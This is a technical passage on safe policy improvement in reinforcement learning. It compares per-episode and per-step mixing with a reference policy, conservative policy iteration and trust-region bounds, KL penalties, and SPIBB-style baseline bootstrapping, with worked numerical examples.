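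The accept-or-reject test is appropriate if the two policies will face different conditions. Suppose a company can keep an old policy at its present site or move to a new site and use a new policy there. A year can be hard at one site but not at the other, so the old policy's best case and the new policy's worst case can occur in the same year.

Minimax regret suits a planner who has no trusted policy and will later be held accountable for missed opportunities. Unlike worst-case planning, it also gives weight to models in which much better returns are possible. One far-fetched model with very high returns can therefore determine the choice of policy, so the planner should check that each model in the set is plausible enough to include. If an inspection before deployment can identify the true conditions, preparing two or three policies may reduce regret more than further optimising a single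 one.

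## Mixing the learned policy with the reference at a fixed rate

The methods so far produce a policy that the operator either adopts or rejects. An operator who only partly trusts the learned policy can instead run it some of the time and the reference policy the rest of the time. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines two ways to do this. In per-episode mixing, the agent draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode, the learned one with probability $\lambda$, and follows it to the end. In per-step mixing, the agent draws again before every action, as in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ in the first section. The same $\lambda$ can give very different returns under the two schemes.

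### Drawing one policy per episode

In any model $P$, per-episode mixing has an expected return of $\lambda R(\pi,P)+(1-\lambda)R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)$. Subtracting the reference's return gives

$$R(\text{mix},P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)=\lambda\,\big(R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)\big).$$

The mixture's gain over the reference is therefore exactly $\lambda$ times the learned policy's gain. Suppose the learned policy gains 5 in the true model and loses 2 in the worst plausible one. With $\lambda=0.3$, the mixture gains 1.5 in the true model and loses 0.6 in the worst. Mixing shrinks the gain and the possible loss in the same proportion, and no $\lambda$ above zero removes the loss.

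The equation holds for every $P$, even if the plausible set excludes the true model. If the learned policy in fact loses 20 per episode, the mixture loses 6. That is ten times the loss the operator planned for, but only 30 per cent of the learned policy's loss. Worst-case planning gives no such limit when the set excludes the true model.

In return, the operator gives up 3.5 per episode if the learned policy really gains 5. With a fixed weight, this regret stays the same in every episode, however much evidence accumulates.

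The equation gives the average expected return before the agent draws a policy. As Li and colleagues point out, the policy it draws may have an expected return below the required minimum. If a hospital mixes two treatment rules this way and assigns 30 per cent of its patients to the new one, those patients bear its full risk and the others bear none.

### Mixing two candidates

Randomising can do more than scale gains and losses when an operator mixes two new policies with different weaknesses. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two plausible models:

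| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Smallest gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First candidate | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second candidate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either candidate, with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither candidate guarantees a gain, but an even mixture of them gains 1/2 in both models. No deterministic policy in this example guarantees a gain, so a planner who considers only deterministic policies can miss the entire possible improvement.

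The reason is that a minimum is concave. Let $G_1(P)$ and $G_2(P)$ be the two candidates' gains in model $P$, and let $q$ be the probability of using the first. Then

$$\min_P\big[q\,G_1(P)+(1-q)\,G_2(P)\big]\;\ge\;q\min_P G_1(P)+(1-q)\min_P G_2(P).$$

The adversary may pick a different model for each candidate on the right side but must pick one model for both on the left, so the two sides differ if no single model is the worst for both. In the example, the left side is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, and the right side is zero.

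Mixing with the reference cannot produce this effect, because the reference's gain over itself is zero in every model. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, which gives the scaling rule above.

Mixing can, however, raise the worst-case return. Suppose the reference returns 10 in one model and 4 in another, while the learned policy returns 3 and 11. With $\lambda=3/7$, the mixture returns 7 in both, which is better than either policy's worst case. It still returns 3 less than the reference in the first model, so an operator who must never do worse than the reference could not use it. If the plausible set is convex and rectangular, no mixture has a better worst case than the robust policy, because the robust policy is optimal in one of the plausible models.

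### Drawing again at every step

With per-step mixing, even a small weight $\lambda$ on the learned policy makes it likely to act at least once over many steps. The probability that the reference policy has chosen all of the first $t$ actions is $(1-\lambda)^t$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.005 after 50 steps, so the learned policy acts at least once with probability 0.995. If a single bad action can do lasting damage, a weight of 0.1 offers almost no protection. To keep the probability that the learned policy acts at least once in 50 steps at 0.1, the operator would need a weight of about 0.002.

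In the example of the machine with four speeds, the reference policy runs at standard speed, the learned policy runs at full speed, and $\lambda=0.1$. In model B, full speed returns 4.74 less than standard speed. Per-episode mixing loses a tenth of that, 0.47, while per-step mixing loses 1.44, because every machine occasionally runs at full speed and one such period can break it permanently. In model A, where full speed gains 7.26 over standard speed, per-step mixing gains 0.92 and per-episode mixing gains 0.73.

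The return of a per-step mixture can lie outside the range of the two policies' returns. In a two-step task that gives a reward of 1 for taking the same action twice, a reference that always goes left and a learned policy that always goes right both get 1. A 50/50 per-step mixture gets only 1/2 on average, because its two actions differ half the time. If the task instead gives a reward of 1 for going left and then right, both policies get 0 and the mixture averages 1/4.

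Li and colleagues avoid this irregularity by mixing neighbouring policies from a set of candidates. Each candidate follows the reference for the first $h$ steps of an episode and the learned policy afterwards, so two neighbours differ in a single step. Only one draw per episode therefore matters, and the return changes linearly with the mixing weight.

### Linear gain and quadratic loss

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows how large a per-step weight can safely be. At each update, its algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share of a new policy into the current one, which serves as the reference.

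The analysis uses the advantage of an action in a state, which is the return from taking the action once and then following the reference, minus the return from following the reference throughout. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of the learned policy's actions over the states the reference visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of the learned policy's expected advantage in any state.

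Adding up the discounted advantages along the mixture's path gives exactly its gain over the reference. At each step the learned policy acts with probability $\lambda$, and the reference's own actions have an average advantage of zero. If the reference has chosen all earlier actions, which has probability $(1-\lambda)^t$ at step $t$, the agent is in the kind of state where $\bar A$ was measured. Otherwise it could be anywhere, and the learned policy's advantage may be lower by up to $2\varepsilon$. Writing $\bar A_t$ for the average advantage at step $t$ along the reference's path, we get

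$$R(\pi_\lambda)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\bar A_t-2\varepsilon\big[1-(1-\lambda)^t\big]\Big)=\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar A-\frac{2\lambda\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)}\Big).$$

Replacing the last denominator with the smaller number $1-\gamma$ gives a simpler bound:

$$R(\pi_\lambda)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\frac{\bar A}{1-\gamma}\,\lambda-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lambda^2 .$$

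The gain is linear in the weight because it requires only one action by the learned policy. The loss is quadratic because it requires two such actions, one that takes the agent away from the reference's usual states and another that turns out badly there. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains the benefit of small changes in the same way, since values estimated for one policy are a good guide to another only if both policies visit similar states.

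The bound is highest at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\bar A}{4\gamma\varepsilon},$$

or at 1 if this is larger. At $\lambda^*$ the guaranteed gain is $\bar A^2/(8\gamma\varepsilon)$, so halving the average advantage cuts it to a quarter.

For the machine in model A, full speed has an advantage of 1.38 over standard while the machine runs and zero once it has broken. The average advantage is 0.95, so the formula's best weight is 0.019, with a guaranteed gain of 0.09. The actual gain at that weight is 0.18, while switching entirely to full speed would gain 7.26. The formula is this cautious because it allows for the learned policy doing badly in unfamiliar states, although this machine has no such states.

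The formula does not protect against errors in the advantages. If model B is true, the advantage of full speed is $-3.89$ and any positive weight lowers the return. Kakade and Langford therefore estimate the average advantage from repeated trials, subtract the possible error before setting the weight, and stop when the estimate is too small. These trials require restarting the agent in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in a hospital. If the advantages are scaled to the range of a single reward and the target accuracy is 5 per cent of the maximum reward, the algorithm stops after at most 28,800 updates.

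*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee also needs accurate values for essentially every state and action, which neural networks and other approximations do not provide. Its method, CRPI, uses value estimates that are provably no higher than the true values. Its bound is again quadratic in the weight, with extra terms for the approximation error. The bound guarantees improvement only over the low estimate, so the true return can still fall from one update to the next.

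They tested the methods on an inventory problem and on a chain of 50 states with rare rewards. On the chain, the original conservative policy iteration learned very slowly and performed poorly. A version with the new value estimates and no mixing had the best average results on both problems, so cautious value estimates helped more than cautious policy updates in these tests.

### From mixtures to trust regions

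Mixtures are inconvenient for neural networks because every update adds another network to store. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any new policy by replacing $\lambda$ with the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the old and new action probabilities. For a per-step mixture, this distance is at most $\lambda$. The quadratic term becomes $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the squared distance, where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest advantage of any single action. The squared distance is at most the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies.

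With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues note that using the penalty the theory recommends would make the steps very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead sets a fixed limit on the divergence. Enforcing this limit in every state is impractical, so they limit the average divergence over visited states, which they call a heuristic. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later showed that limiting the average still bounds how much return one update can lose, though it does not guarantee a gain.

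Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler successor, widely used to train language models. For each sampled action, it compares the new probability with the old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. The total variation distance is half the average of $|\text{ratio}-1|$ over the old policy's actions. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets PPO as limiting a single-action estimate of this distance.

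That estimate does not account for how common the action is. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the ratio and exceeds the limit but adds only 0.0005 to the distance, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.59 stays within the limit and adds 0.045. Cai and colleagues weight each term by the action's old probability and extend the improvement bound to other measures of distance. Their best version, a weighted KL limit, raised the average score over the standard method by 50 per cent in mathematics and 14 per cent in coding, across eight benchmarks.

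All these methods limit how far each update can move from the previous policy. Many small updates can still end far from the policy the operator originally trusted, and the limited losses from each update can add up to a large total loss.

### Staying close to the behaviour policy offline

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses per-step mixing to learn from recorded data, with the behaviour policy as the reference. Its method, CPQL, modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. CPQL estimates values from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, without correcting for the behaviour policy's choice of actions in those steps. It therefore estimates the value of a per-step mixture of the learned and behaviour policies.

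They prove that this mixture is at least as good as the behaviour policy if the penalty on rare actions is large enough to outweigh the sampling errors. The price appears in their bound on the loss against the optimal policy. With $\lambda$ as the weight on the learned policy (they use the letter for the other weight), one term of the bound is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D,$$

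where $\bar D$ is the average total variation distance between the optimal policy and the behaviour policy. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\bar D=0.1$, it equals $20(1-\lambda)$, and returns themselves span only 20. Another term is proportional to $\lambda$ and grows as the learned policy takes actions that the behaviour policy seldom takes. A high weight on the behaviour policy is therefore attractive only if that policy is already good.

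On 15 D4RL datasets of simulated walking robots, CPQL averaged 83.5, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 49.6 for simple imitation of the data. It came within 2 per cent of the best of nine methods on 22 of 29 datasets. Kim and Oh acknowledge that performance may fall on low-quality data. The proofs apply to the mixture itself, but the practical algorithm uses the mixture only to estimate values and trains a separate network to choose actions.

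### Penalising distance from the reference

Instead of fixing how often the reference acts, the planner can charge a price $\tau$ for departing from it. In each state, the planner maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the action, net of later penalties, and the second sum is the KL divergence. The solution has the same form as RRPI's update, except that the reference stays fixed:

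$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

With a uniform reference, the penalty simply rewards randomness, which researchers call entropy regularisation.

The table compares this with mixing in a single state. The learned policy in the mixture always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

| Action | Estimated value | Reference | Mixture, $\lambda=0.3$ | KL penalty, $\tau=1$ |
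|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Rare | 8 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Untried | 20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The KL-penalised policy never takes an action that the reference never takes, however high its estimated value, while the mixture takes the untried action 30 per cent of the time. But the mixture takes every action at least 70 per cent as often as the reference does, and the KL penalty sets no such minimum. For example, if the estimated value of the rare action rises from 8 to 12, the penalised policy takes it 99 per cent of the time.

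The reference has zero penalty and the penalised policy must score at least as well, so the policy's divergence from the reference is at most its estimated gain divided by $\tau$. This limit loosens when the planner overestimates an action's value, which is when the operator most needs a tight one.

A fixed limit on the divergence in every state is stronger. If the limit is $\kappa$ per step, the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes of $H$ steps is at most $\kappa H$. This holds in any model because both policies face the same transition probabilities, which cancel. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected loss is at most $\sqrt{\kappa H/2}$ times the range of possible returns. With $\kappa=0.01$ and 50 steps, this bound is half the range, so small deviations compound here as they do in per-step mixing.

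### When a penalty amounts to robustness

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves that planning for the worst reward function in a set, with known transitions, is equivalent to subtracting a penalty that depends on the policy. If the rewards in each state may be wrong by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$, the penalty is $\rho$ times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. With four actions, this length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/2 for the uniform policy, so the penalty favours randomising.

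For the KL penalty, the adversary subtracts $\tau\log(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s))$ from the reward of each action. In the table, this lowers the rare action's reward from 8 to 6.07 and raises the usual action's from 5 to 6.07. Both actions are then equally good, so the planner cannot gain by shifting more probability to either.

In the construction that Derman and colleagues use, the set of possible rewards depends on the policy, so an operator could not write it down beforehand. A fixed set gives the same penalty if it links the changes to different actions. It contains every list of reductions $f(a)$ that satisfies

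$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{f(a)/\tau}\le 1 .$$

Each reduction is at most $\tau\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s))$. This bound is $2.3\tau$ for an action that the reference takes 10 per cent of the time and $6.9\tau$ for one it takes 0.1 per cent of the time. If the true value of the rare action in the table is 2, its estimate is 6 too high, which is far outside the set for $\tau=1$. The penalised policy then returns 1.77 less than the reference, whereas a mixture that puts an extra weight of 0.3 on the rare action would return only 0.81 less.

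According to Derman and colleagues, Husain et al. (2021) and Brekelmans et al. (2022) connected general penalties to uncertain rewards, and Eysenbach and Levine (2022) related entropy regularisation to robustness against changes in either rewards or transitions.

For general errors in the transition model, a penalty on the policy alone is not enough. If $\rho_P$ is the radius for transition errors and $v$ the list of state values, the penalty that Derman and colleagues derive is

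$$\big(\rho+\gamma\,\rho_P\,\lVert v\rVert\big)\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert .$$

It stays positive even when all states have the same value, and so no change in the transition probabilities could affect the return, because it allows for the impossible probabilities that Ho and colleagues criticised. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 states, the convergence proof requires $\rho_P$ to be at most about 0.011.

On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating the uniform policy with this penalty took 0.02 seconds, versus 54.8 seconds for ordinary robust evaluation. But a KL penalty towards a reference does not replace a plausible set of transition models. RRPI (2026) combines the two.

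### Choosing the weight from a loss budget

Suppose an operator can accept an average loss of at most $B$ per episode compared with the reference. The scaling rule leads to a simple procedure for per-episode mixing:

1. For each candidate policy, find the largest loss $L$ against the reference over the plausible set, comparing both policies inside each model. If this is too hard to compute, subtract a lower bound on the candidate's return from an upper bound on the reference's.
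2. If $L$ is zero or negative, adopt the candidate outright. Otherwise set $\lambda=\min(1,\,B/L)$.
3. Multiply each candidate's weight by its expected gain and choose the candidate with the highest result.
4. Repeat the calculation with a limit on the loss that does not depend on the plausible set. This gives the weight that would stay within the budget even if the set were wrong.

If the requirement is a minimum return $F$ instead of a maximum loss, Li and colleagues choose the weight at which the mixed lower bounds equal $F$. With $\underline R$ for a lower bound on return, this gives

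$$\lambda=\frac{\underline R(\pi_{\text{ref}})-F}{\underline R(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\underline R(\pi)} .$$

They use the learned policy alone if its own lower bound reaches $F$, and the reference alone if neither bound does.

For per-step mixing, each mixture is itself an ordinary policy, so the operator can compute its worst case for several weights and use the largest weight that stays within the budget. The operator should not divide the budget by the loss, because the return is not linear in the weight.

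The table applies these rules to the machine, with standard speed as the reference and a budget of 0.6. The last row holds whatever the breakdown risks are. In any model, standard speed returns at most 20 and full speed at least 4, so the loss cannot exceed 16.

| Scheme | Weight on the new speed | Gain if A is true | Loss if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk, per episode | 0.398 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
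| Brisk, per step | 0.271 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Full, per episode | 0.127 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Full, per step | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Full, per episode, any breakdown risks | 0.038 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Full speed gains more when run alone, but brisk speed makes better use of a small budget because it gains 2.4 per unit risked, compared with 1.5 for full speed. Per-episode mixing also does better than per-step mixing here, but it is unsuitable if every machine must stay within the budget on its own, because a machine that draws brisk speed has an expected loss of 1.51 in model B.

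If each of 100 machines were assigned independently with a weight of 0.398, about 40 would run at brisk speed on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The operator can avoid this variation by randomly choosing exactly 39 machines to run at brisk speed, which limits the expected total loss in model B to 59, just under the budget of 60.

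## Keeping the reference policy where data are scarce

A single mixing weight applies equally to every state, although a planner usually knows some parts of the environment much better than others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the reference policy. SPIBB optimises the rest of the policy on the nominal model. It needs the reference policy's action probabilities, which *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates from the data when they were not recorded.

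### One state with four actions

Suppose the reference policy is a clinic's treatment rule, and the records contain 200 visits to one state. The estimated value of a treatment in that state is the return, in the nominal model, from giving it once and then following the reference policy.

| Treatment | Reference probability | Count | Estimated value | SPIBB, threshold 10 | Relaxed SPIBB, threshold 10 |
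|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 120 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative | 0.35 | 70 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Weak | 0.04 | 8 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Novel | 0.01 | 2 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 10, Weak and Novel keep their probabilities. The remaining probability of 0.95 goes to Alternative because its estimated value is higher than Usual's, and the average estimated value rises from 5.30 to 5.90. SPIBB then recomputes the values for the new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing.

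The relaxed version never raises the probability of a rare action but may lower it. Here it drops Weak, which brings the average to 6.02. This version has no guarantee, because Weak's true value may be higher than the estimate from eight observations, but it did better than the strict version in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

Raising the threshold moves the policy from the nominal optimum to the reference in jumps, which happen at counts that occur in the data. At 2 or below, no treatment counts as rare and the planner always gives Novel. From 3 to 8, only Novel counts as rare, so it keeps its reference probability and Alternative gets the other 0.99. From 9 to 70, the planner chooses the policy in the table. Above 70, the policy stays at the reference, because at most Usual is free to change and there is no other free treatment for it to exchange probability with.

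A mixture that puts weight 0.22 on the nominal optimum has the same estimated gain as SPIBB, but it gets that gain by giving Novel far more often.

| Policy | Probability of Novel | Gain if the estimates are right | Gain if Novel is really worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mixture, $\lambda=0.22$ | 0.23 | 0.60 | −0.94 |
| Nominal optimum | 1 | 2.70 | −4.23 |

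An error in Novel's value does not affect SPIBB's gain, because the new policy and the reference give Novel equally often. But SPIBB is conservative. If Novel really is worth 8, SPIBB forgoes 2.10 of the possible gain of 2.70. It also learns slowly, since the clinic would need about 800 more visits to this state to observe Novel eight more times.

An advantage of the mixture is that a weight of 0.22 changes at most 22 per cent of decisions, whichever estimates are wrong, while SPIBB changes 60 per cent here. If Alternative is really worth 4 despite its 70 observations, SPIBB does 0.60 worse than the reference. An operator worried about such errors can mix the SPIBB policy with the reference, which shrinks its gains and losses as the previous section described.

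### The count that the guarantee demands

Let $m$ be the threshold and $V_{\max}$ a bound on the absolute value of any policy's return. If the reference collected the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the SPIBB policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$R(\pi,P^*)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*)\;\ge\;\Big[R(\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat P)\Big]-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} .$$

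The bracket is the gain in the nominal model. It cannot be negative, because SPIBB could have kept the reference.

The proof groups each frequently observed action with any rare actions that follow it, up to the next free choice. The new policy and the reference handle rare actions identically, so each group acts as a single step, and the data contain at least $m$ examples of it. The square root is the L1 radius for $m$ observations, slightly enlarged to also cover estimated rewards. For any policy that SPIBB may choose, the nominal and true returns differ by at most $2V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times this radius. The nominal return can be too high for the new policy and too low for the reference, so the two errors add, which gives the factor of 4.

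To limit the loss to $\zeta$ without relying on the nominal gain, the planner needs

$$m=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}.$$

With ten states, four actions, $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.95$ and a permitted loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the logarithm is 14.3 and the factor in front of it is 1.28 million, so the threshold is about 18.3 million visits. Reaching it for all forty state-action pairs takes more than 730 million recorded transitions. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 25 times higher. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound on the error in return is twice as large as necessary. Proving this would cut the threshold to a quarter, or about 4.6 million visits at $\gamma=0.95$.

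Experimenters typically set the threshold between 3 and 20. At 10, the formula gives a maximum loss of 135 times $V_{\max}$, although the values of two policies can't differ by more than twice $V_{\max}$. In this example, the error term exceeds that limit for every threshold below about 46,000. The guarantee therefore rules out no possible loss at the thresholds people use, and the case for SPIBB depends on its performance in tests.

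### Performance at low thresholds

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets from a 25-cell grid, where the reference policy returned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Planning on the nominal model improved on the reference on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even with large datasets, because some state-action pairs occurred only once or twice. An ordinary robust planner did worse still, because its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not go to the goal. Relaxed SPIBB beat the reference even on average over the worst 1 per cent of runs.

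They also combined SPIBB with DQN, which estimates action values with a neural network, and trained it 300 times to steer a simulated helicopter. Because the task's states are continuous, the SPIBB version counted similar states as partial observations of one another. Plain DQN did worse than the reference on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst tenth of runs. The SPIBB version beat the reference on average at thresholds of 1 and above, and in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

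*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) compared SPIBB with methods that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions but still let the planner choose them. Over 10,000 runs on each of two problems, the penalty methods did better on average, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

Scholl and colleagues tuned every method separately for each problem, which an operator with only recorded data cannot do. This tuning matters most for penalties. In the 25-cell grid, a penalty on rewards worked very well on average when set to 0.003, but at 0.004 the agent ignored the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved as if there were no penalty. By contrast, SPIBB gradually became more cautious as its threshold rose.

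### Spending an error budget

SPIBB treats an action with nine observations and one with eleven completely differently if the threshold is 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget $\varepsilon$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon,\qquad e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{2SA}{\delta}} .$$

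Changing the probability of an action uses more of the budget if the action is rare in the data. With ten states and $\delta=0.05$, the errors in the clinic example are 0.35 for Usual, 0.46 for Alternative, 1.36 for Weak and 2.72 for Novel. Moving one percentage point of probability from Usual to Alternative therefore uses 0.008 of the budget, while moving it from Usual to Novel uses 0.031.

With a budget of 0.75, the best policy gives Alternative with probability 0.905 and Novel with probability 0.095. Its estimated gain is 0.89, compared with 0.60 for SPIBB. If Novel is really worth 1, the gain falls to 0.30, so the soft method allows a limited risk that SPIBB rules out. In the experiments of Nadjahi and colleagues, the soft method beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs, and was less sensitive to its parameter setting.

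They also claimed a guarantee, but Scholl and colleagues showed that it does not hold. The proof assumed that the average error at the next state-action pair is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one. Suppose an action leads to $n$ states with equal probability. Each state gets about $1/n$ of the visits, so its error is about $\sqrt n$ times larger. The assumption fails if $\sqrt n>1/\gamma$, so with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, two next states are enough to break it. Scholl and colleagues also tested randomly generated problems and found none with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

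Their corrected method also requires the new policy to score at least as well as the reference in every state when each action is valued at the average return recorded after it. The loss is then at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ bounds the return of any single run. The proof adds up discounted advantages along the new policy's path, as Kakade and Langford did. The added condition makes the estimated part of each advantage non-negative, and the budget limits the estimation error to $\varepsilon G_{\max}$. The proof requires the recorded returns for each state-action pair to be independent.

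To keep the loss to at most a tenth of $G_{\max}$ at $\gamma=0.95$, the budget must be 0.005. In the clinic example, this budget lets the planner move only 0.6 per cent of the probability from Usual to Alternative. Switching completely from one action to another takes about 2.4 million observations of each action. That is far fewer than SPIBB's 18.3 million but still more than most operators can collect.

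Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantee on Wet Chicken, a problem with 25 states in which a boat receives more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The reference policy scored 29.5 and the best policy scored 43.1. Scholl and colleagues chose a budget that guaranteed a score of at least 21.5. The table shows the average score of the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs.

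| Recorded steps | Corrected soft method | Same, with errors based on the variance of returns | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

No run fell below its guaranteed score, which suggests the bounds are loose. DUIPI is a penalty method that subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation. With a million steps it guaranteed 37.6, but its guarantee assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between errors. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out because the same guarantee of 21.5 would have required about two million visits per state-action pair.

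### Lowering the required count

Much of SPIBB's threshold comes from the factor $2^S$, which allows for an action that can lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the action led to state 1, then, if not, whether it led to state 2, and so on. Each question has two answers, so $2^S$ becomes 4. The proof must now cover up to $S^2A$ states, but this number appears only inside the logarithm, which becomes $\log(8S^2A^2/\delta)$. The split is used only in the proof, so the data and the algorithm stay the same.

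Their second method also replaces the L1 radius with an interval from the beta distribution, which is the posterior for a single unknown probability under a flat prior. The table gives the resulting thresholds for four actions and the same $\delta$, $\gamma$ and permitted loss as before.

| States | SPIBB | Two-answer questions | With beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3 million | 15.9 million | 11.1 million |
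| 100 | 101 million | 21.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million | 22.5 million |

The improvement is large for big problems, but the new proof does not change the factor of 1.28 million that comes from the horizon and the permitted loss. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are infeasible in practice.

In their experiments, they therefore started from an ordinary SPIBB threshold, computed the loss it permits, and ran SPIBB again with the lower threshold that permits the same loss. On the 25-cell grid, for example, a threshold of 20 becomes about 11. With beta intervals, the policy needed about half as much data to begin improving on the reference. But at both thresholds the permitted loss is larger than any possible loss, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of choosing a lower threshold.

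Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, extend SPIBB to agents that cannot observe the full state. They treat the current observation together with the agent's memory as the state, which is valid if a finite memory is enough to predict what happens next. The next observation determines the next memory, so each action can lead to only some of the states, which they use to tighten the bound.

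Another way to reach the threshold is to pool observations. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, assume that the planner is given which state-action pairs follow the same probability formula, even if the numbers in it are unknown. On a frozen lake, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. Their version of SPIBB adds up the counts of all pairs with identical formulas. If all forty pairs in the ten-state example shared one formula, the requirement would fall from 11.1 million visits each to about 280,000. The method doesn't pool pairs whose formulas are related but different, so it uses less of the structure than the interval-tightening of Schnitzer and colleagues.

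They also remove actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst, no optimal policy takes it, so the planner does not need to estimate its consequences. A version of this step that needs more computation uses the probability formulas to find further actions to remove. They report that the techniques together reduce the data needed for safe policy improvement by several orders of magnitude.

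### Changing only a few decisions

A doctor's treatment rule may not be written down, and a hospital may prefer a short list of changes to a whole new policy. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) propose DPRL, a method that identifies decision points, which are states where some action has both a count above the threshold and an estimated value at least as high as the reference's average. DPRL chooses only among such actions at decision points and defers to the current decision-maker everywhere else, so it does not need the reference's probabilities for training.

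In the clinic example with a threshold of 10, only Alternative qualifies, because Usual's value of 5 is below the average of 5.30. DPRL's policy always gives Alternative, for an estimated gain of 0.70. SPIBB's policy would still give Weak and Novel as often as the clinic does now.

DPRL also uses the recorded stretches of each run between decision points to estimate which decision point the agent reaches next and how much reward it collects on the way. Suppose a common action leads to hundreds of different states, each seen only once or twice, and nearly all of these runs end well. A planner that penalises rarely visited states avoids the action despite plenty of evidence for it, whereas DPRL can use that evidence. Sharma and colleagues prove bounds that depend on the threshold and the data but not on the number of states and actions.

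### Shielding

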